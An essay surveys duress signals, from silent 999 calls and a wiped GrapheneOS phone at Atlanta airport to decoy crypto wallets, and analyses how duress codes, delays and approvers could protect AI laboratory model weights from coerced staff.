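Someone who calls 999 from a British mobile phone and does not speak hears a recorded message telling them to press 55. If they do, the call goes to the police, and otherwise it normally ends. Silence alone cannot count as a signal because phones in pockets and bags often call 999 by accident.

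The weakness of the 55 option is that many people do not know they have to press anything. In 2013 Kerry Power rang 999 from her home in Plymouth and said nothing, apparently believing that the police would come. She did not press 55, and the call ended. Her former partner killed her. The police watchdog later supported a campaign to publicise the 55 option. Few failed signals leave a record, and hers did only because the telephone system logged the call.

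### A wiped phone at Atlanta airport

US prosecutors charged Samuel Tunick, an Atlanta activist, over a GrapheneOS duress PIN. Rough Draft Atlanta (2025), a local news outlet, reported in December that a grand jury had indicted him for destroying evidence on his phone. Welty's *Giving Police a Duress Code Instead of a Passcode to a Phone* describes the case from the court file. Border officers stopped Tunick on 24 January 2025 as he came home from a holiday and demanded his passcode. He gave them a code that wiped the phone, and they let him leave the airport. He was indicted on 13 November and arrested on 3 December. He faces up to five years in prison.

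The two sides disagree about why the officers wanted the phone. The officers told Tunick they were looking for child abuse images. Cybernews' *DHS lied about why it searched activist's GrapheneOS phone* describes an internal email ordering the search after an alert about suspected terrorist activity. Tunick belonged to a movement against a police training centre, and according to It's FOSS the government has never presented evidence tying him to a related crime. His lawyers have asked the court to suppress the evidence. A judge heard the motion on 20 July 2026 and had not ruled when Welty wrote.

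Welty, who teaches criminal law at the University of North Carolina, doubts online commenters' suggestion that Tunick is safe because an officer typed the code. The statute covers anyone who "takes any action" to keep the government from taking property, and handing over the code seems to qualify.

Remillard (2026), in *What everyone is missing about Samuel Tunick and the GrapheneOS duress PIN*, makes a different argument against the charge. The indictment accuses Tunick of deleting the phone's "digital contents", and Remillard argues that a duress PIN doesn't do that. Modern phones encrypt their data, and Android Authority's *I use a duress PIN to protect my data* (2025) explains that the PIN erases the keys needed to decrypt it. The data may still be on the chip in permanently unreadable form. The distinction is technically sound, but I doubt it will carry much weight with a jury, and the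 words Welty relies on do not require anything to be destroyed.

Android Authority reports that experts who spoke to the *Guardian* had not seen a similar case. Other uses of the duress PIN may have gone unreported, because a thief who wipes a stolen phone has no reason to tell anybody and the owner may never learn of it. *GrapheneOS says its data-wiping "duress" password is perfectly legal* (Maruccia, 2026) reports that the developers see the PIN as a minor option within a much broader design.

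The Android Authority writer, who has set a duress PIN on his own phone, praises its subtlety because the phone neither asks for confirmation nor announces the wipe. The officers in Atlanta did notice, however. He would like a gentler version, in which a second PIN opens a harmless profile with no banking apps or private messages. GrapheneOS's community considers that less secure than a wipe, but it would give a border officer something to look at and the owner a better chance of getting through the encounter.

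### Decoy wallets

Several hardware wallets, small devices that store the keys to a person's cryptocurrency, already let the owner set a second PIN or passphrase that opens a separate wallet. The owner can keep a modest sum there to surrender to a robber.

Jameson Lopp, a security engineer, keeps a public list of hundreds of physical attacks on cryptocurrency owners. There seems to be no well-documented case in which a decoy wallet fooled the attacker. One explanation is that the trick rarely works. Attackers often choose a victim because they know roughly what he owns, sometimes from the public ledger of transactions, so a wallet containing $500 will not persuade them. They also know that hidden wallets exist, and a victim who has handed over everything cannot prove it. The feature may therefore prolong the violence against people who never used it.

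The other explanation is that duress codes work but their successes go unreported. An owner who fooled a gang still has his coins, and giving an interview could prompt the gang to come back.

### What the silence means

In most fields, the record of duress signals is incomplete. People who signal successfully have reasons to keep quiet, and so do the organisations that receive the signal, since explaining how it worked would help future coercers. Failures often leave no witness: the pilots of the planes hijacked on 11 September died, as did most of the captured SOE agents. The recorded cases tend to be good stories, and writers repeat them until a handful of incidents looks like a pattern. Articles about covert signals often cite Denton's blinking but rarely mention routine uses, such as a bank clerk entering a duress code and going home unhurt.

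False alarms suffer from the opposite problem in some fields. They bring police cars, fines and delayed passengers, so somebody writes them down.

A low count can also have several causes. Suppose 100 people are coerced in a year, half of them get a chance to signal, a fifth of those take it, and the listener recognises and records half of the signals. Five signals will be on record. There would also be five if only five people had been coerced and all of them had signalled successfully. An organisation that confuses the two cases may scrap an alarm that works but is rarely needed, or trust one that is rarely used when it is needed.

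Measuring how often duress signals are used requires counting coercions separately from signals. Of the fields covered here, only bank robbery has good data of this kind. The FBI recorded each robbery whether or not an alarm sounded, so it could calculate how often staff used their alarms. Piracy reports give the number of coercions but not the number of signals.

Few travellers seem to need a duress PIN for phone searches at the American border, but an activist with a file faces quite different odds from the average traveller. The border agency says it searched the devices of fewer than 0.01% of international travellers last year, according to WABI's *Activist faces federal charge after airport phone search* (2026). At that average rate, someone who entered the country ten times would have less than a 0.1% chance of a search. But the agency also says it takes account of travel history and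 law enforcement alerts, and officers searched Tunick after an alert.

In the hostage robberies in Belfast and Tonbridge, the operators clearly needed to signal duress but stayed silent because they feared for their families. On 11 September the need was just as clear, but the crews may never have been able to send a signal. The table summarizes the public record for each field.

| Field | Real uses on record | False alarms | Outcome |
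|---|---|---|---|
| Duress codes on burglar alarms | No count | No full count; many duress-type alarms a day in Hamilton, Canada, in 2023 | New panels leave the factory with the feature off |
| Bank hold-up alarms | 92.7% of robberies where installed, early 2008 | No count | Unknown how many sounded before the robber left |
| Emergency PINs at cash machines | None | None | No machine is known to have had one |
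| Panic buttons at cash machines, Oakland | None | 500 in under six months | The police asked the bank to remove them |
| SOE radio checks | Lauwers and Norman; no full count | Frequent lapses by free agents, uncounted | London ignored one and reprimanded the other |
| Nuclear custody | No public count | No public count | Secret |
| Family-hostage robberies | Susan Lawlor's hotline call; no full count | No count | The gang beat her and emptied the safe; she survived |
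| State threats to relatives | No count | No count | Unknown |
| Fake voting credentials | Experiments only | 8 of 92 test users voted with the wrong credential | No evidence from a real election |
| Aircraft code 7500 | No count; none recorded on 11 September 2001 | No count; cases include New York in 2018 and Schiphol in 2019 | Large police response to mistakes |
| Ship security alerts | No public count | No public count | Unknown |
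| Prisoners on film | Denton in 1966, *Pueblo* crew in 1968; no full count | Not applicable | Viewers understood both; the *Pueblo* crew suffered for it |
| Signal for Help | At least one rescue, Kentucky, 2021 | No count | Police freed the girl |
| Ask for ANI | No complete public count | No count | Long-term effect on victims unknown |
| Silent 999 calls with 55 | No complete public count | Accidental silent calls are common | Kerry Power did not press 55, and the call ended |
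| Phone duress PINs | One alleged use, Atlanta, 2025 | No count | Data gone; owner awaiting a ruling |
| Decoy cryptocurrency wallets | No well-documented case | Not applicable | Unknown |

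## Whether duress signals could work in AI laboratories

No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it gives duress codes to staff who have access to model weights, and no published security plan for the industry seems to recommend them. A laboratory might have such codes without disclosing them, but it would gain little from the secrecy, because a sound scheme has to work even against a coercer who knows it exists. American nuclear regulators publish the requirement for duress codes and keep only the codes and procedures secret.

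### Coercion in the published security plans

The published plans treat coercion as a threat. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. One is extortion, including threats against an employee's friends and family. RAND notes that a state can jail people, but even a minor criminal can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them.

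RAND also defined five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. Protection against a company's own staff begins at SL3, whose summary includes approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme and a way for staff to report security risks. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity, and SL5 adds personal protection for people who handle sensitive material. None of these summaries includes a duress code.

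*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a more detailed plan for the top security level. It is a first draft written for a non-profit task force, with advice from security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic who do not necessarily endorse it. The draft would keep model weights on a network with no outside connections, in rooms that nobody enters alone. Its controls on access, login and physical entry do not mention duress codes. However, it leaves the details of vetting and monitoring staff to a separate document and takes its building rules from the standard for US intelligence facilities, and either of these could still include a duress alarm.

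In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach that level and lists personnel security among its needs. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards for its models, promised controls against basic insider risk but treated sophisticated or state-compromised insiders as outside the standard Anthropic was then applying. An engineer whose parents are under threat from a foreign government would be in the excluded group. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

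An older standard for ordinary organisations, ISO/IEC 17799, seems to have included duress signals. Auditors' checklists for its 2000 edition, *Code of practice for information security management*, include a duress alarm for computer users who might be coerced. The 2005 edition seems to have dropped this as a separate control but kept a remark about high-risk workplaces in its guidance on reporting incidents. ISO/IEC then renumbered that edition as 27002 without changing its technical content. It is unclear whether the remark survived in the next edition, *Code of practice for information security controls* (2013).

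The closest academic proposal is *Principles of Authentication* (Peisert, Talbot and Kroeger, 2013), which concerns critical systems such as nuclear command. It argues that a login should establish both who the person is and whether she is acting freely. Fingerprints, video and other measurements would establish her identity, and a short secret would show whether she is acting freely. The secret could be as simple as three digits, because a coercer has little time to guess it. Peisert and his co-authors did not build or test the system.

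### Four places for a code

The rest of this section is design analysis, since no AI developer has reported building or testing any of these arrangements. A coerced employee could send a signal at four obvious points: at the door, at login, when requesting to export weights, and when calling the security desk.

CDU's *Duress Alarm Guide* (2019), from an Australian university, suggests considering monitored alarms for buildings with critical assets or highly confidential information, and says duress alarms must supplement ordinary safety measures. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would put two interlocking doors at every entrance to the most sensitive rooms, with sensors to stop a second person from entering. An armed attacker could hardly follow an employee through those doors, so he would more likely send her in alone and hold someone else hostage outside. As with an office alarm, a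 duress code should open both doors while alerting the guards.

**The login.** Modern logins leave little room for a duress PIN. RAND's measures for SL2 include hardware security keys, small devices that staff plug into a computer or hold against a phone. Passkeys stored on a phone or laptop work in much the same way:

1. When the employee registers, the device creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which goes to the server.
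2. At each login the server sends a random challenge.
3. She enters her PIN, and the device itself checks it.
4. If the PIN is right, the device signs the challenge with the private key, and the server checks the signature.

The server receives only confirmation that the security key accepted the user, not the PIN itself, so it cannot distinguish a normal PIN from a duress PIN. Fingerprints have the same limitation, because the confirmation does not identify which finger the user scanned. A manufacturer could build a security key that accepted two PINs and signed with a different private key for each, but common security keys accept only one PIN.

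A laboratory could get round this by registering two credentials for each employee, because the server can tell them apart by their public keys. An employee might use one key every day and keep a second that looks the same but also raises an alarm. This requires no new kind of hardware. But she must have the second key with her when the coercer arrives, and a coercer who knows the system will ask for both and choose. He then has at least an even chance of avoiding the alarm, and probably a better one, since the everyday key will be more scratched.

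Putting both credentials on one device under two account names removes the scratches as a clue, but the login screen may show the coercer both names. Every extra credential also needs a procedure for replacing it when the employee loses it. Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people recover lost cryptographic keys, warn that recovery must not create a weaker path for theft or coercion. If an employee can replace a lost key with a phone call, a coercer can force her to make that call.

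It seems better to use the hardware key only to prove identity, then ask the operator for a separate word that the server checks. This follows the division that Peisert and colleagues proposed. The word could come from a list like Stefanov and Atallah's, so that any listed word except the operator's own signals duress. The PIN on the device then no longer matters.

Asking for the code word when an operator requests an export, meaning a copy of model weights out of protected storage, has an advantage over asking at login, because a coercer who takes over the operator's session will still be asked for it. An export also has a natural delay, since staff expect a sensitive request to wait for approval but expect a door to open at once.

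A coerced employee might call the security desk to arrange a visitor or explain an odd login while the coercer listens. The employee could signal duress with an agreed phrase, such as asking whether the north car park is open. The desk must then respond without revealing the signal. Hardison (2000), writing for security guards, describes a control room announcing a duress alarm in the east lobby over the radio. An intruder with a radio could hear the announcement and take a hostage, so the desk also needs a neutral phrase for sending guards.

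### How many of the alarms would be real

The formula used for cash machines also applies here. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 staff who each enter a code four times a day on 250 working days, for a total of 5 million entries a year. If staff send a duress signal by mistake once in a million entries, the laboratory would receive 5 false alarms a year. If a real signal comes once in twenty years, about 1% of all alarms would be real.

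If the system requires the code only when someone requests an export, and there are 2,000 requests a year, mistakes fall to 0.002 a year. About 96% of alarms would then be real, if the coercion is aimed at exports. These figures are all assumptions, and the table shows how much the results depend on them.

| Where staff enter the code | Mistaken signals | False alarms a year | Real signals a year | Share real |
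|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every door and login | 1 in 1 million | 5 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Exports only | 1 in 1 million | 0.002 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Exports only, with a tenth of the coercion aimed there | 1 in 1 million | 0.002 | 0.005 | 71% |
| Exports only | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 20% |
| Exports only | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.25% |

The error rate is the weakest assumption. People who type a code every few weeks may not get as good at it as people who type one four times a day. In the Boston park experiment, about one person in ten failed to vote with the right credential on the first attempt. At that rate, 2,000 exports would produce around 200 false alarms. A list of dissimilar words would catch most spelling mistakes, but not an employee who remembers the wrong word. Restricting the code to exports therefore helps only if the people who make exports practise it.

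A low share of real alarms is also less damaging here than at a cash machine. Five false alarms a year is one every ten weeks, few enough for a laboratory to investigate each one quietly and thoroughly. A high share has a different drawback, since at 0.052 alarms a year the responders would wait about 19 years for the first one, and most would never have seen an alarm before. Regular drills would solve that, but they should run on a separate training screen. If staff practise on the real system, a coercer can make his victim say that her signal was a drill.

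### What the laboratory does next

A laboratory that receives a duress signal in an export request could delay the export, block it with a false error message, hand over a decoy file or contact the employee privately.

A silent delay works only if every export is delayed. If ordinary requests go through in ten minutes and one made under duress takes a day, the coercer can infer that the operator sent a signal. Holding all 2,000 exports for 24 hours would prevent that inference, but researchers would lose a day on every legitimate request and would press for exceptions. RAND lists a "time-buffered review" among its monitoring measures for SL4, which might provide such a delay for reasons unrelated to coercion.

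The size of the weights also helps, because large files take longer to steal. RAND estimates that frontier models' weights take up terabytes, and its SL4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Copying two terabytes would take about four and a half hours over a link of one gigabit per second, and more than 18 days over one capped at ten megabits per second. With such a cap, a duress signal would still be useful if it arrived an hour late. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about these caps. Some thought they were very effective and easy to work with, while others thought they were useless and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

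Blocking the export and showing a plausible error message is a poor choice. If the coercer thinks there is an even chance that his victim will signal, and 2% of ordinary exports fail with the same message, then seeing it should raise his estimate that she signalled to about 98% (0.5 ÷ 0.51). Even if one ordinary export in five failed, the figure would be 83%. The fault would become convincing only if the system broke down so often that nobody could use it. If every export is delayed, his estimate stays at 50%, because he sees the same thing whether or not she signals.

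The coercer can check a decoy file, which is the problem Clark and Hengartner found with false information. He can run the stolen model and compare its answers with those of the public version. An older model would pass a casual test, but giving one away is still a loss, and a state with skilled engineers would notice the substitution. An encrypted file whose key stays in the laboratory takes longer to expose, but it fails as soon as he tries to use it, perhaps while he still holds the hostages. I would use a decoy only if the police expected the hostages to be safe before anyone could test it.

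Contacting a coerced operator privately is useless while an armed man is in the room, but it may be the only useful response when the coercion comes by telephone. The contact has to look like something that happens to everybody, such as a routine equipment check or a one-to-one meeting already in the calendar. A message headed "urgent security matter" would give the operator away if somebody else were reading her phone, much as the postmistress Susan Lawlor said a ringing phone had exposed her.

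### If the security team is compromised

A duress signal usually goes to the security team, but the coercer may have somebody on that team. RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and security staff are insiders with unusually wide access. An AI laboratory could follow Harsha and Atallah in letting an outside body read the signal.

Adding recipients makes a signal harder to suppress but easier to leak. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of working for the coercer, independently of the others. With one recipient, the risks of suppression and of a leak are both 2%. With two, the chance that both suppress the signal falls to 0.04%, but the chance that at least one tells the coercer rises to about 4%. The insider-threat programme in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues would coordinate five departments: information security, personnel security, legal, human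 resources and physical security. If one person in each saw every signal, the risk of a leak would be almost 10%.

A leaked signal is probably worse for the employee than a suppressed one, because the coercer learns that she resisted. Two recipients, one inside the laboratory and one outside, therefore seem sensible. The outside recipient needs only a name, a time and instructions, not an account of what she was exporting. Other departments can learn of the signal when they need to act.

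### When other people must approve

The draft standard requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on model weights, and at least one must hold the highest of five staff clearances. Peisert and colleagues suggest requiring a majority of a group, so that one coerced member can't decide the outcome. A coercer can still succeed with one victim if the victim's colleagues approve requests without checking them.

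A colleague who approves forty ordinary export requests a month will tend to approve a coerced one too. A duress word in the request makes his approval somewhat useful again, even if only the responder sees the signal. He approves as usual, the export enters its normal waiting period, and the responder stops it then. Because he doesn't know about the coercion, he doesn't have to act surprised or invent a reason to refuse, and he can't accidentally give the requester away.

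The US government guidance that the draft builds on suggests rotating approval duty to make collusion harder. Rotation also makes it harder for a coercer to know whose family to threaten. If the system picks an approver at random from 20 people after each request arrives, a coercer who controls one of them has a 5% chance per request of getting that person. His chance of getting that person at least once passes 50% at the fourteenth request, so the system needs to limit repeated requests.

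Some of the experts consulted by RAND wanted to cut the number of people with access to model weights to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. A smaller group gives a coercer fewer people to threaten, but it also makes the next approver easier to predict. A laboratory can have many possible approvers and still limit access to the weights if approvers can authorise an export but cannot carry one out.

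If I had to choose, I would put several approvers and a universal delay ahead of a duress code, because they work even when the employee is too frightened to signal, as many are. Of the three, only the code alerts others that somebody is in danger.

### Armed men in an engineer's home

This section tests the design against three cases. In the first, men enter an engineer's home at ten at night, hold her partner hostage and tell her to send them the model's weights.

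In a laboratory that followed the SL5 draft, she couldn't request the export from home, because the protected network has no outside connections. The men would have to send her to work in the morning, where she would need a second person beside her and a second approval. In a less protected laboratory, she might be able to log in and request the export from her kitchen. She would use her hardware key, enter the wrong bird from the list to signal duress, and get the usual message that the request will be reviewed and released after 24 hours. The responder would call the police, who would watch the house from a distance.

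The code helps most in this case because the engineer cannot speak and the men are in a known place. The drawback of the delay is that men who expected to leave with a file in an hour now have to decide whether to stay for a day with two hostages. Publicising the rule should make the laboratory a less attractive target, since no employee can deliver anything overnight. A determined gang could respond by planning a longer kidnapping or using violence, as Lawlor's captors did.

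The weights may also be too large to move to the house. The men would then need somewhere else to send them, and that destination would be evidence for the police.

### A phone call about parents abroad

In the second case, a caller tells an engineer that her parents in another country will lose their home, or be arrested, unless she helps. Nobody is watching her at work. She has weeks to think about it and can talk to a colleague over lunch.

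A hidden code adds little secrecy here, though a coerced employee may still find it easier to enter a word on an export form than to report the threat openly. The form helps only if the person threatening her wants an export. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of the techniques behind AI progress can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. There is no form to fill in before a conversation, so she would need a way to signal that isn't tied to any particular act.

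A coercer may also draw an operator in before making any threat. The 2024 report describes an adversary who persuades someone to do a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threatens to expose her unless she continues. He can hide whom he works for and pose as someone whose aims she shares. By the time she understands what is happening, she has broken a rule. People in her position will not use a duress signal that leads straight to a disciplinary hearing. The laboratory would have to promise in advance that a signal sent early counts strongly in her favour, and keep that promise.

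The main difficulty is what the laboratory can offer her in return for signalling. It can withdraw her access and help her contact the authorities, but it can't protect her parents. The draft's insider programme would suspend access when signs of risk appear. This is a reasonable way to protect the weights, but it could reveal that she had signalled unless the change looked routine.

### A device demanded at a border

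In the third case, border officers take an engineer's work phone or laptop and ask her to unlock it. The coercer is an official with legal powers and may be acting lawfully. RAND gives the example of Sidd Bikkannavar, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. When he returned to the United States from Chile, officers detained him and pressured him into letting them search his NASA-issued phone.

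A code that wipes the device is a bad choice because using it can lead to prosecution, as the case of Samuel Tunick shows. A code that unlocks the phone and alerts the laboratory would be less drastic, but the phone may have no connection in an inspection room, and sending a covert signal during a lawful search might raise legal questions. The laboratory's lawyers should settle those questions before anyone travels.

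Most of the danger disappears if the engineer travels with a device that holds no weights or keys, and if the laboratory suspends her access for the length of the trip. She can then unlock the device and truthfully say that it gives no access to anything important. These measures also protect against searches she doesn't know about, which she can't report with a duress signal. RAND mentions reports that Chinese officials may have copied the contents of a laptop belonging to the US commerce secretary, Carlos Gutierrez, during a visit in late 2007.

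A missing message could still be a useful signal. Before a flight, a traveling employee agrees to send an ordinary message within three hours of landing. If it doesn't arrive, the laboratory assumes that someone else has had her device and cancels its credentials. Delayed flights and flat batteries will cause false alarms, but each one costs only a replacement device. She can report any search openly afterwards, and the laboratory can examine or discard the device.

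### Issuing the code to everybody

Giving duress codes to all staff avoids singling out employees from certain countries, which a laboratory might be tempted to do because governments put pressure on people through relatives they can reach. Armed robbers don't choose victims by nationality. If only some employees had a code, their colleagues would see them as suspects, and it would let a coercer know whom to question about it. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues similarly grades vetting and monitoring by how much access a person has.

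Even if all staff have the code, the consequences of using it can fall unequally. Suppose 10% of staff have relatives within reach of a government that makes such threats, and each of them is ten times as likely as other staff to need the code. That group would send about 53% of the real signals (1 ÷ 1.9). If everyone who signalled lost their sensitive work, the group would suffer more than half of the losses and would quickly learn not to signal. Issuing the code only to that group would miss the other 47% of real signals.

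The claim is right about who should receive a code but incomplete about fairness. Whether the scheme singles people out depends mostly on whether an employee who uses her code keeps her pay and prospects, and on who decides when she can return to her old work. The training also matters. If every example in it concerns an engineer from the same country, the staff will understand whom the laboratory has in mind, even though everyone has a code.
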